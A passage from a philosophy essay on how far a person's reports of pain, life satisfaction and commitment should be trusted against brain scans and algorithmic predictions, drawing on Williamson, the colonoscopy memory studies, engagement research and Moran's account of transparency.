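His own best argument for infallibility starts from the idea that people use the word "pain" mainly to tell others that they find a sensation unpleasant. Suppose two people move their hands towards a fire and have identical sensations throughout. One says that it has begun to hurt while the other still finds it pleasantly warm. It seems more natural to say that one is in pain and the other isn't than to insist that one of them is wrong. On this view a sensation becomes a pain when the person judges it unpleasant, so her judgment can't be mistaken. To allow for a headache that she hasn't stopped to think about, a defender can add that a sensation also counts as pain if she would judge it unpleasant on noticing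 it. Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, defends infallibility differently, by arguing that a belief can sometimes be a desire.

Two unusual conditions test Langland-Hassan's proposal. People with *pain asymbolia*, caused by particular kinds of brain damage, say that a harmful stimulus hurts but don't try to avoid it, and may even laugh. If pain requires finding the sensation unpleasant, they aren't in pain. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, defend the usual view that they are, though their pain lacks the element that distresses and motivates other people. In a 1999 case, by contrast, a patient could hardly locate or describe a painful stimulus but clearly disliked it and wanted no more. Langland-Hassan is inclined to say that this patient was in pain, though he calls the reasons for his proposal less than conclusive and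 thinks that pain may have no single essential component.

The administration doesn't have to settle how to use the word "pain." Its reason to change the schedule is that the resident finds the sensation unpleasant. A scan for the sensory part of pain would be a poor basis for the decision if it found that part in someone who was laughing about it, or didn't find it in someone who was miserable. The resident's judgment is harder to separate from the facts when it concerns unpleasantness, which matters most for the decision, than when it concerns the sensation's location or quality.

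Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about people's knowledge of their current experience. He suspects that people base much of what they say about their experience on what they believe about the world, since they know the world better. If he is right, a resident who has decided that the schedule is bad for backs may describe as pain what she would otherwise have called stiffness. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt sampled a person's experiences and examined her reports in detail, but they still disagreed afterwards about introspection, with Hurlburt optimistic and Schwitzgebel sceptical. However, people rarely attend to the blurred edges of the visual field, the example discussed earlier, whereas a bad back is hard to ignore. His doubts seem to weaken a description of a mild ache more than a complaint of severe pain.

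### A pain that fades too slowly to notice

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the most discussed argument against guaranteed access to one's own mind. He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is. This is slightly weaker than being self-intimating, because she may not have stopped to think about it. Williamson's main example is feeling cold, but the argument works equally well for pain.

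Suppose the resident's back is agonising at six in the evening, and the pain fades to nothing by midnight, so gradually that she can't detect any change from one millisecond to the next. She attends to whether it hurts all evening, so whenever she is in a position to know, she does know. Four claims about this case follow.

1. If it hurts at some moment, she knows at that moment that it hurts.
2. If she knows at some moment that it hurts, it still hurts a millisecond later.
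3. It hurts at six.
4. It doesn't hurt at midnight.

It hurts at six, so the first claim implies that she knows at six that it hurts. The second claim then implies that it still hurts a millisecond later. She knows that too, so it hurts a millisecond after that. After 21.6 million such steps, we conclude that it hurts at midnight, which contradicts the fourth claim. It hurts at six and not at midnight by stipulation, so either the first or the second claim is false. Williamson rejects the first, that pain is luminous.

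He keeps the second because he thinks knowledge has to be safe from error. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but is seeing a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put outside. This isn't knowledge, because the person would have gone on believing it just after the rain stopped. Similarly, if the resident's pain is about to end, she could easily still believe a moment later that it hurts, when it doesn't. So even her true belief in the last moment of pain isn't safe enough to be knowledge.

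Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that safety only rules out false beliefs in similar situations. If her belief that it hurts ended exactly when the pain did, it would never be false. This could happen if awareness partly constitutes pain, so that a person never believes she is in pain when she isn't, provided she has considered the question as carefully as she can. Berker doesn't try to prove that such a link exists. He objects that Williamson's argument works only if there is no such link, and defenders of luminosity usually believe there is one.

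Srinivasan answers that people don't form beliefs so precisely. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot" will be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. The resident might stop believing that it hurts at the right instant, but she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer. In case a constitutive link between pain and belief rules that out, Srinivasan also makes the argument using degrees of confidence. Suppose that in the last moment of pain the resident is just confident enough to count as believing that it hurts. A millisecond later the pain has gone, and she is almost as confident, though not quite enough to count as believing. Srinivasan thinks that so much misplaced confidence in such a similar situation prevents the earlier belief from being knowledge. Berker argues that this version also assumes away a link that defenders accept, this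 time between the feeling and the person's degree of confidence. Srinivasan concedes that a determined defender can always deny that the two moments are similar enough, but thinks that doing so would be perverse.

Even if Williamson is right, his argument does little to help the administration. It establishes ignorance only near the point where the pain stops, when there is almost none left. At seven in the evening the resident is nowhere near that point, so her belief that it hurts is safe. The argument also concerns pain she doesn't know about, so it gives a reason to distrust "I'm fine", not "it hurts". A more sensitive instrument might detect the last traces of the ache after she had lost track of them, but those would be too slight to justify changing a work schedule.

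### Reading pain from the brain

Doctors have long wanted a measure of pain that doesn't depend on what the patient says, partly because some patients can't speak. Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, described self-report as the gold standard and wrote that earlier attempts to replace it had failed. They trained a computer to distinguish painful from harmless heat using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in the blood. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain*, a later review, gives the accuracy as 86.6 per cent in the data used to develop the method and 74.6 per cent in a separate test, which it regards as a form of prospective validation.

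The best-known attempt is *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013), which describes four studies with 114 participants, who were healthy volunteers according to a New England Journal of Medicine summary. The team applied heat to the volunteers' forearms and used machine learning to find a pattern of activity across the brain that predicted how much pain each person felt. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that in 90 to 100 per cent of participants, this signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and seeing distressing pictures related to social rejection. The signature followed the pain people felt more closely than the heat applied to them, and the opiate remifentanil substantially reduced the signature's response.

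The signature did less well in a broader test. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compares 18 studies of 15 people each. Six involved pain from heat, pressure or rectal stretching, and the other 12 involved unpleasant emotions or demanding mental tasks. The signature correctly identified 73 per cent of the people in pain and 92 per cent of the others.

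The signature would therefore be a bad way to check complaints. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 residents who complain of back pain are in pain, and the signature works as well for them as it did in the 18 studies. It would miss 243 of the 900 and correctly clear 92 of the other 100. If an administration rejected the complaints of all 335 people with a clear scan, it would be wrong about roughly 73 per cent of them.

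The signature may also miss some changes in pain. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebo treatments had only very small effects on the signature, and concluded that placebos relieve pain largely through other brain mechanisms. The signature can't show whether placebos relieve pain or only change what people say about it, because it may not measure the part of pain that a placebo relieves.

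Researchers have since added a second signature for influences on pain other than the strength of the stimulus. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that the two signatures together explained 25.7 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of single painful stimuli, and 89.4 per cent when the researchers averaged 25 stimuli at a time. But they grouped stimuli that people had rated similarly, so they needed the ratings before they could average. They note that stimuli could be grouped in other ways, such as by treatment. The resident's ache on a particular Tuesday happens only once, so it can't be averaged like pulses of heat that a laboratory can easily repeat.

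*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that brain signatures trained on other aspects of pain failed to predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. A new signature built to predict those expressions hardly overlapped with the existing ones. A predictor that learns about the resident's pain from a camera may therefore be measuring something different from one that learns from her ratings.

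The most awkward result for brain measures of pain comes from people who can't feel it. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people with a genetic mutation that stops pain signals from reaching the brain but leaves touch intact, and four people of similar age without it. Each received 24 sharp one-second prods on the back of the right hand. Both groups rated the strength of the sensation at about 4.5 out of 10. The comparison group rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two people with the mutation felt none. Yet both of them showed normal activity in the so-called pain matrix, the brain regions that usually respond when something hurts.

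With only six participants, the lack of a significant difference between the groups doesn't show that their responses were the same. But the study had two clear cases of these regions responding without pain, and one is enough to show that they can. The study doesn't directly refute Wager's signature, since Salomons and colleagues measured the amount of activity in broad regions, not the signature's detailed pattern. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* suggests that much of the activity reflects how strongly a stimulus grabs attention, since harmless touches and sounds produce very similar responses if they are equally attention-grabbing. Some less prominent features of brain activity may be more specific to pain. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a recent review, adds that the response in these regions doesn't always grow with the pain people feel and depends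 heavily on novelty, expectation and attention.

All these experiments used brief, deliberately inflicted pain, whereas the resident's ache has lasted for weeks. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) recommends judging a method by its accuracy, its reliability and its *informativity*, or how relevant its results are to the question. A test could accurately detect pain from heat on the forearm and still have little relevance to the pain in her back.

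Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues studied patients closer to her case in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (2023). They implanted electrodes in the brains of four people with severe nerve pain that treatment hadn't relieved. Several times a day for months, the participants rated their pain and the electrodes recorded their brain activity. Machine-learning models could predict from the recordings how severe each person's pain was. The predictions relied mainly on sustained activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead. This tended to differ from the brief activity seen when the researchers caused pain in a task, which is another reason not to use a brain signature of sudden pain to test a report of chronic pain.

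Four people are too few to show that the method would work for most patients. It also requires brain surgery, which few residents would agree to just to confirm that they have back pain. Like the tests of digital twins, the study scored the models against each participant's own ratings, so it can't show that a model would be right when its estimate differed from the patient's rating. A model could still be very valuable if the patient later lost the ability to speak.

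### Whether it hurts, how much, and whether it is worse

In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain, the field's main scientific and professional body, revised its definition of pain, describing it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that is. In the accompanying notes, the association adds that "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected". It also warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons, and says that a person who can't communicate may still be in pain.

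One can respect a report of pain without certifying that it is true. The association's rule is a professional version of first-person authority because it concerns how to treat people who say they hurt. Under the definition, the resident can be in pain without an injury, so the administration can't refute her report with a clear scan of her spine.

She deserves the most trust on whether her back hurts at all. If she can be mistaken about this, it is probably only when the sensation is faint or she has a rare disorder, and no existing brain measure is good enough to identify such cases in someone with an ordinary backache. The forecast that she will comply in three months doesn't count against her report either. But the arguments for her authority all concern mistakes, and a person who can't be mistaken about her pain can still lie about it. An administration that wants to doubt her should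 therefore look for evidence about her honesty, such as complaints that appear only before unpopular shifts. A predictor might be quite good at finding this evidence, but the administration should remember that honest people in pain also have reasons to avoid unpopular shifts.

Her report of how much it hurts deserves less weight, though it can still be informative. In *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, researchers had participants rate their pain at different temperatures before the main experiment, and sent home three people whose ratings were too inconsistent. Among the rest, temperature explained about 80 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings on average, a figure somewhat raised by the exclusions. This shows how closely each person's own ratings follow the heat, but not whether her 6 is the same as a colleague's 6. The administration would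 need to know that if it could give only one of them a better shift.

"How much does it hurt?" may also be two questions. In *Pain Intensities*, Soland distinguishes how intense the sensation is from how unpleasant it is, and cites a 2013 experiment in which hypnotic suggestion changed the unpleasantness but not the sensation's intensity. Soland argues that the sensation's intensity depends on how much attention the brain gives to the signal. This would explain why heat feels so much more intense at about 108 degrees Fahrenheit, where it starts to hurt, than at 106, and why a demanding task reduces pain.

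If Soland is right, asking the resident to rate her back pain may make it worse, because she has to think about it. Her 7 could be accurate while she fills in the form but too high for most of her shift. The administration would learn more by asking at several ordinary moments, and by asking separately how strong the ache is and how much it bothers her. If it has to choose between those two questions, how much the ache bothers her is the better guide to whether she needs help.

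The resident's claim that her back hurts more than it did last month is the easiest to challenge. Like her comparison with last year's satisfaction, it relies on memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maja Spener (2024) treats attending to a present experience and recalling a past one as separate methods with different weaknesses. Spener argues that researchers should check the reliability of each in the setting where they use it. The resident might also have started to use the scale differently. After one terrible night, a pain she used to call a 6 may seem like a 4, so she could report an improvement when her pain had not changed.

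If she rated her back pain every day last month, the administration should again check those ratings first, then tell her about any conflict and ask what she meant. She may reply that the pain is no stronger but now lasts all afternoon, which a single daily rating wouldn't show. If the administration has only records of how she moved and slept, it has less reason to correct her, because gardening can also make a person move stiffly and a noisy neighbour can disturb their sleep.

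## Weighing a report of satisfaction

The resident also says that she is less satisfied than she was last year. She could mean that she feels worse during the day, that she remembers the past few months as bad, or that she thinks her life as a whole is going less well. One of these can be true without the others. She might enjoy most of her afternoons, remember the spring for one dreadful week, and still rate her life highly because her daughter has recovered from an illness.

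Researchers measure overall life satisfaction separately from particular emotions and experiences. *Worker Stress, Burnout, and Wellbeing Before and During the COVID-19 Restrictions* asked British workers to rate their lives overall from 0 to 10 and to report how often they had felt each of 16 emotions at work during the past month. It also had them reconstruct their experiences from diary entries.

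The resident can say how she feels now just by paying attention. Saying how the past few months have felt requires her to remember them and reduce hundreds of hours to one judgment. Judging her life as a whole also requires something to compare it with, such as last year or her colleagues' lives, and a standard for what a good life includes. Each of these steps can introduce an error. For example, she may rate her life lower because a friend has just been promoted, although nothing in her own life has changed.

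Her choice of standard is different because it is partly a decision. If she thinks evenings with her family matter more than money, the administration can't correct her by pointing to her pay. Her judgment of her life is therefore weaker evidence of how her months have gone than a diary of her moods would be, but it includes her view of what matters, which the diary would leave out.

### Being wrong about one's own happiness

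Even a report of present feeling can be mistaken. Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that people may often make serious errors about their present and past feelings, which he calls "affective ignorance". His main example is moods, which can greatly affect the quality of someone's experience even when she can't detect them. People sometimes notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. Similarly, the resident might be slightly tense for months, stop noticing it, and say she feels fine while enjoying her dinners less.

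A person can consciously have a feeling without noticing it. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* compares this to a reader whose mind wanders. The reader consciously has the wandering thoughts, but for a while she doesn't notice that she has stopped following the page.

A second source of error is that happiness may include more than current feelings. *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (Haybron 2022) describes Haybron's theory that being happy consists substantially in dispositions, such as a tendency towards a relaxed or cheerful mood. A reviewer of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it obvious, once Haybron has pointed it out, that happiness involves more than conscious emotional states. On this theory, the resident could feel fine at her desk and still be in a state where any small setback would ruin her day. She can't discover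 that by introspection alone. A predictor with months of records of her temper and sleep might know it better than she does, and this is probably its best claim to know how happy she is.

The argument shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. To count them, researchers would need a measure of mood that they trusted more than people's reports, and the same problem arose with brain scans for pain. Affective ignorance seems to give more reason to doubt "I'm fine" than a complaint, since someone who complains has at least noticed something. But a resident who is angry about her schedule could overlook a steady contentment with the rest of her life.

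The philosopher L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that a person's life goes well for her when she is satisfied with it, provided that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It must not depend on ignorance of facts that would change her mind, and the values behind it must be her own, not the result of manipulation or conditioning. He discusses a woman who is happy for years with a partner who is secretly unfaithful. On Sumner's view, when she finds out, it is up to her to decide whether those years were a waste or were good anyway.

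Haybron's cases cause some trouble for Sumner's view. Suppose the resident is satisfied with her life partly because she believes she is relaxed, when she has been tense for months. Her satisfaction depends on a false belief about something she cares about, so it isn't fully informed. The predictor could show her the records, but Sumner's view only supports telling her and asking again whether she is satisfied. If she looks at the records and says she would rather be tense in work she believes in than calm in work that bores her, the administration has no further fact to correct her with.

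Her answer also shows how little Haybron's argument would permit a ruler to do. On his theory, she would still be less happy than she had thought. But his theory covers only happiness, so a ruler who wanted to make her calmer against her wishes would also have to assume that calm is best for her. The two views are therefore mostly compatible. Good data might correct the resident about her mood, but she would still be the one to say whether a life with that mood is acceptable to her.

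The administration could abuse Sumner's conditions by dismissing any complaint as uninformed. To use the first condition honestly, it would have to tell her which fact she is missing and see whether she changes her mind. The second condition can count against the administration's own forecast. If she rates her life 7 next spring because nobody listened to her complaints and she has stopped expecting anything better, the administration has lowered her standard, and Sumner would give her answer less weight.

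### Pain as patients felt it and as they remembered it

A medical trial shows how people's memory of pain can differ from what they felt at the time. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients rated their pain about once a minute. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This extra time hurt less than what came before, so the procedure ended less painfully, but the patients still went through all the earlier pain.

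| | Usual procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the longer procedure remembered about 10 per cent less discomfort. The raw difference in how many returned could have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the longer group, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 96 per cent.

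The length of the procedure barely correlated (0.10) with how much discomfort people remembered. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993) describes a similar result with films, some pleasant and some as unpleasant as an amputation. People's judgments at the end reflected the most intense moment and the last one, and seeing a version three times as long made no separate difference. Psychologists call these patterns the *peak-end rule* and *duration neglect*.

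The patients' memories were still useful. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or at the end (0.33). The longer group also did not suffer more overall. They happened to have slightly less pain earlier on, so average pain multiplied by time was about equal in the two groups. The trial's surprising result is that adding mildly unpleasant minutes can improve a memory.

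When a patient's ratings during a procedure conflict with her memory of it, which to rely on depends on what the ruler has to decide. Ratings made at the time are better evidence of how much a procedure or a work schedule makes people suffer, because people give them while the suffering is happening. Her memory matters more for predicting whether she will agree to go through it again. Of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45 per cent came back, against 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. None of the pain ratings made during the procedure significantly predicted who would return. A predictor trained only on return visits would therefore give a hospital some information about patients' memories but very little about their pain during the procedure.

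Redelmeier and his colleagues had a good reason to improve the memories, since repeat examinations can prevent deaths from cancer. A ruler might do the same for worse reasons. If the administration judged its schedules by what residents remembered, it could end every exhausting shift with an easy fifteen minutes and get better ratings without making the rest of the shift any easier. Ratings made during the shift would be harder to improve in this way. But the resident has to live with her memories and may reasonably care about them. When the choice affects only her, the administration could show her both her ratings from the time and her later judgment, and let her decide which matters more.

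### What a satisfaction score adds to other data

A score such as 7 out of 10 has no unit, and critics doubt that it measures anything. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested such scores using decades of annual surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They looked at how satisfied people were with their job, partner, home or health, and whether they changed jobs, separated, moved house or went into hospital the following year.

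They first compared the satisfaction score with a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The single score predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. For separations in Australia, the model with the score explained 19.3 per cent of the variation and the model with the facts explained 19.1 per cent. For job changes in the United Kingdom, the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. All the models also accounted for each person's age, the survey year and how often they tended to leave, so the score alone explains less than these figures suggest.

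Even if the score does better in this comparison, it may not add information, since the score and the facts might carry the same information. In their next test, which is closer to what the administration needs, Kaiser and Oswald put both into one model and compared each person with their own average. The pattern hardly changed. When people were less satisfied than usual, they were more likely to leave the following year, even after allowing for changes in income and family. The relationship was also fairly close to a straight line, which suggests that people use the steps of the scale consistently.

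The administration's predictor would have far more data than this, so the score might add less to its forecasts. Some people may also have given a low score because they had already decided to leave. Kaiser and Oswald used departures as their test because nobody can check feelings directly. If a predictor correctly predicted every departure, the score would be unnecessary for that purpose, but the predictor might still not show how dissatisfied people were, particularly those who couldn't afford to go.

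Predicting the score itself has proved difficult. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) trained several algorithms on surveys of more than a million people and tested them on people whose data were not used in training. The table gives the share of the variation in life satisfaction that the best algorithm explained, where 0 per cent means it did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

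| Data used | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard facts, such as age, income, health and family | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Nearly everything in the survey | 32% | 24% | 28% |

No model can realistically be expected to predict life satisfaction perfectly, because people's answers vary with passing moods. When researchers ask the same people twice, their ratings correlate at about 0.59, and Oparina and colleagues treat 59 per cent as the most that any model could explain. The best models explain about half of that, and even they rely partly on what people say about themselves. The larger dataset left out direct questions about wellbeing and mental health but included people's descriptions of their own personalities. In the British data, worrying a lot and feeling very relaxed were among the three best predictors.

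Other studies have reached a similar level. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning* explained 31.2 per cent of the variation in students' life satisfaction with the best five predictors, and only 33.6 per cent with all 37.

Suppose that ratings in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points. Guessing the average for everyone would typically miss a person's rating by about 2 points. A model that explains 30 per cent of the variation would typically miss by about 1.7 points, and one at the 59 per cent ceiling by about 1.3.

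Some studies report much higher figures, but on a different measure. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of 19,000 people in Denmark and reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent. Accuracy here is the share of people put in the right category, so, as with the forecasts about resuscitation, a model can score well by giving everyone the most common answer. The paper also reports a score that counts each category equally, which is only 73 per cent.

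The digital twins discussed earlier did no better at telling people apart. Their correlation of about 0.2 with people's own answers accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, though most of the questions weren't about life satisfaction. The administration's predictor might do much better with daily records of one person. It might pass the 59 per cent ceiling by predicting that she will be in a bad mood on the day of the survey, but this would improve its forecast of her answer without improving its estimate of how satisfied she is with her life.

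### Predicting conduct and missing satisfaction

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping someone will take it away. The host may correctly predict what she will do next and still misjudge what she wants.

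Their model applies this to someone scrolling through an online platform. She has a reflective side, which decides whether to visit, and an impulsive side, which sometimes makes her look at one more item. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her reflective side on average. Her time is worth W per item elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to her impulsive side, and then she goes on to the next one whether or not she is still interested. On average,

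items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each line covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time she stays after losing interest. This extra time increases the number of items she views but reduces her benefit. If her net benefit would be negative, she decides on reflection to stay away altogether.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and her interest lasts for 10 items on average. The platform then makes its content steadily harder to put down without making it any better.

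| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

When her visits grow from 10 items to 15, she may be about to quit, though the platform might take the growth as a sign that it is pleasing her more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, she uses the platform most at exactly the point where she gets no benefit. But longer visits can also be a good sign. If p were 0 and better content held her interest for 15 items, her net benefit would be 7.5. The platform can't use the length of her visits to tell these cases apart, however accurately it predicts that length.

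The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, but someone could object that people also deceive themselves when they reflect. They may say they want documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who does. The model also can't show how often, in practice, people's use of something fails to reflect how much they benefit from it.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between engagement and satisfaction on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely people were to react to them. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Users preferred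 the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, and among political tweets they liked the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

Predicting people's reactions was a poor guide to what they wanted, though not a useless one, and for political tweets it was worse than showing the latest. Asking people also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. People can sincerely endorse a selection that leaves them less well informed.

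A more recent study of the same site, now called X, suggests why the algorithm goes wrong. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans about their values and compared them with the values expressed in posts. People's values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30, but to conflict with those the algorithm promoted, with a correlation of −0.15. In a repeat of the study, the correlation with the promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

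People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well. Their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. X's algorithm may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, it would treat an argument as a sign of strong interest and show people more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and they had few replies to analyze. But an administration could easily make the same mistake with a resident who reads every notice about the new schedule and answers all of them.

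### The resident's 7 out of 10

The administration can infer little about the resident's satisfaction from the forecast that she will comply. In Kleinberg's model, the platform can at least conclude that a user who keeps coming back expects some benefit, because she is free to stay away. If she had to visit, the last row of the table would show 19 items viewed and a net benefit of −4. The resident can't easily stay away from her job, so she may work every shift on a schedule that makes her life worse.

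The forecast that she will rate her life 7 is more relevant, but it is a rough tool for judging her complaint. If she would have said 8 last year, she is claiming a fall of one point, which is smaller than the typical error of the best survey models. The administration could also miss the fall because of how it groups scores. *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students* follows an OECD convention that counts any score from 7 to 10 as high. If the administration does the same, it would put her 8 and her 7 in one category and record no change. That study is about students who do well in tests but are dissatisfied with their lives, which is a reason not to treat a good attendance record as a sign of contentment.

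If last year's records show that she has fallen below her usual score, Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that the fall means something. A single point could be ordinary variation, though, so the administration should ask her again a few weeks later. It could also ask her to rate how she feels at random moments on working days and days off. If she feels worse mainly at work, the ratings support her complaint without relying on her memory. If she feels much as she did before, the administration should show her the ratings and ask what she meant. She may say that her days are pleasant enough but that she no longer sees her friends in the evening, and that her life is worse without them. That is consistent with the ratings, and the administration should believe her.

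If she instead writes 4 next spring, the administration can't use its forecast to argue that she is really a 7. The predictor was forecasting what she would write, and it would have been wrong.

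## Weighing a statement of commitment

Only the resident's remaining claim, that she will not give up her day of worship, conflicts with the forecast that she will comply. It isn't clear that she was making a forecast of her own. If she was, the administration should probably believe the predictor, because people often predict their own conduct badly.

### Thinking about the day, not about herself

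If an official asks her whether she values her day of worship, she will probably think about the day itself, including what it is for, who would miss her, and whether it matters more than a shift. She is unlikely to count the services she has attended, which is what an official would have to do to work out the answer without asking her.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described this habit in 1982 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you look through your attitude to the thing it is about. Richard Moran made it central to his agentialist theory in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). In *Replies to Critics* (2007), he explains that transparency is a standard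 for rational people, which they can fail to meet. They should answer a question about what they believe using the same reasons that would justify an answer about the world.

Transparency fits commitments better than it fits desires. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003), a set of course notes on the book, points out that people can often truly say they want something that isn't worth wanting. A smoker might say this about a cigarette. It would be much odder for the resident to say she stands by her day of worship but sees nothing in it worth keeping.

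Nishi Shah and David Velleman object that thinking about a question may create a new attitude instead of revealing an old one. If the resident had drifted away from her religion over the past year, the official's question might make her think about it properly and become attached to it again. Her answer would then be poor evidence of what she valued last week. But the administration mainly needs to know what she values now, and her answer could still be right about that. If she settled the matter twenty years ago, she needn't reconsider it to answer the official. On Sarah Paul's account, remembering a decision normally makes it reasonable to believe that one still has the intention.

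Transparency alone doesn't establish agentialism. Alex Byrne thinks transparency is just a reliable rule for going from "it's snowing" to "I believe that it's snowing". Nobody reasons from a premise she doesn't believe, so anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about herself. If transparency were only that, the resident would have a good way to find out her attitudes, and the administration could ask whether the predictor had a better one.

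### Moran's argument

Moran thinks that this misses the resident's part in determining the answer. He calls a question about yourself *theoretical* if you answer it by discovering something, and *deliberative* if you answer it by making up your mind. "What will I wear?" could be a request for a prediction, which a flatmate who knows your habits might supply, but usually you answer it by choosing. Similarly, "I don't know how I feel about that" can mean that you can't identify a feeling you have, or that you haven't made up your mind.

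He next claims that someone who reaches a conclusion on a deliberative question has thereby formed the attitude. He imagines thinking about how to handle a situation with a friend and concluding that, on balance, he doesn't want to tell the friend what a reader said about his manuscript. He doesn't then have to make himself want this. If he had been working out what his friend ought to want, he would still have had to persuade him.

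So while the resident is deciding, evidence about what she is likely to think is irrelevant. This explains how she can say what she thinks without observing herself. Moran also has to show that what she says amounts to knowledge. He argues that nobody could reason without a right to assume that their reasons shape their attitudes. If the resident has that right, she may report the conclusion of her reasoning as her attitude.

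Suppose she treats her commitment only as a fact to forecast. She asks the predictor what she will do about her day of worship, learns that she will give it up, and reports this as her position. She still has to decide whether to give it up, but she has stopped trying to. Moran compares this to tossing a coin to settle a question and then tossing it again to make sure. The first toss could settle the question only if the person accepted the result, and by tossing again they withdraw that acceptance.

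More accurate information about herself would not solve the problem. Moran describes a patient in therapy who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she believes someone has betrayed her, but who can't see any betrayal when she thinks about the man himself. She may be right about her own belief, but she knows it only as she might know a stranger's, and she can't revise it by thinking about what he did. Andreotta (2022), in *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show*, similarly argues that if we could know our commitments only through evidence, we would relate to them as if watching films of our inner lives. Brie Gertler, who thinks evidence is always enough for self-knowledge, has replied to this charge, but Andreotta doesn't think her reply succeeds.

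The course notes raise the difficulty that the patient's hidden belief might be a sound response to what the man did, while the view she can defend is wishful thinking. Likewise, the resident could give sincere reasons for keeping her day of worship while her unacknowledged sense that the day has become a burden fits the facts better. Moran can accept that people sometimes answer badly, because his argument is about who has to answer the question.

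### The gambler's resolution and the smoker's promise

Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943) describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. The next day he comes near a gaming table and counts on his resolution to hold him back. He remembers making it, but the memory doesn't stop him, and he has to decide again.

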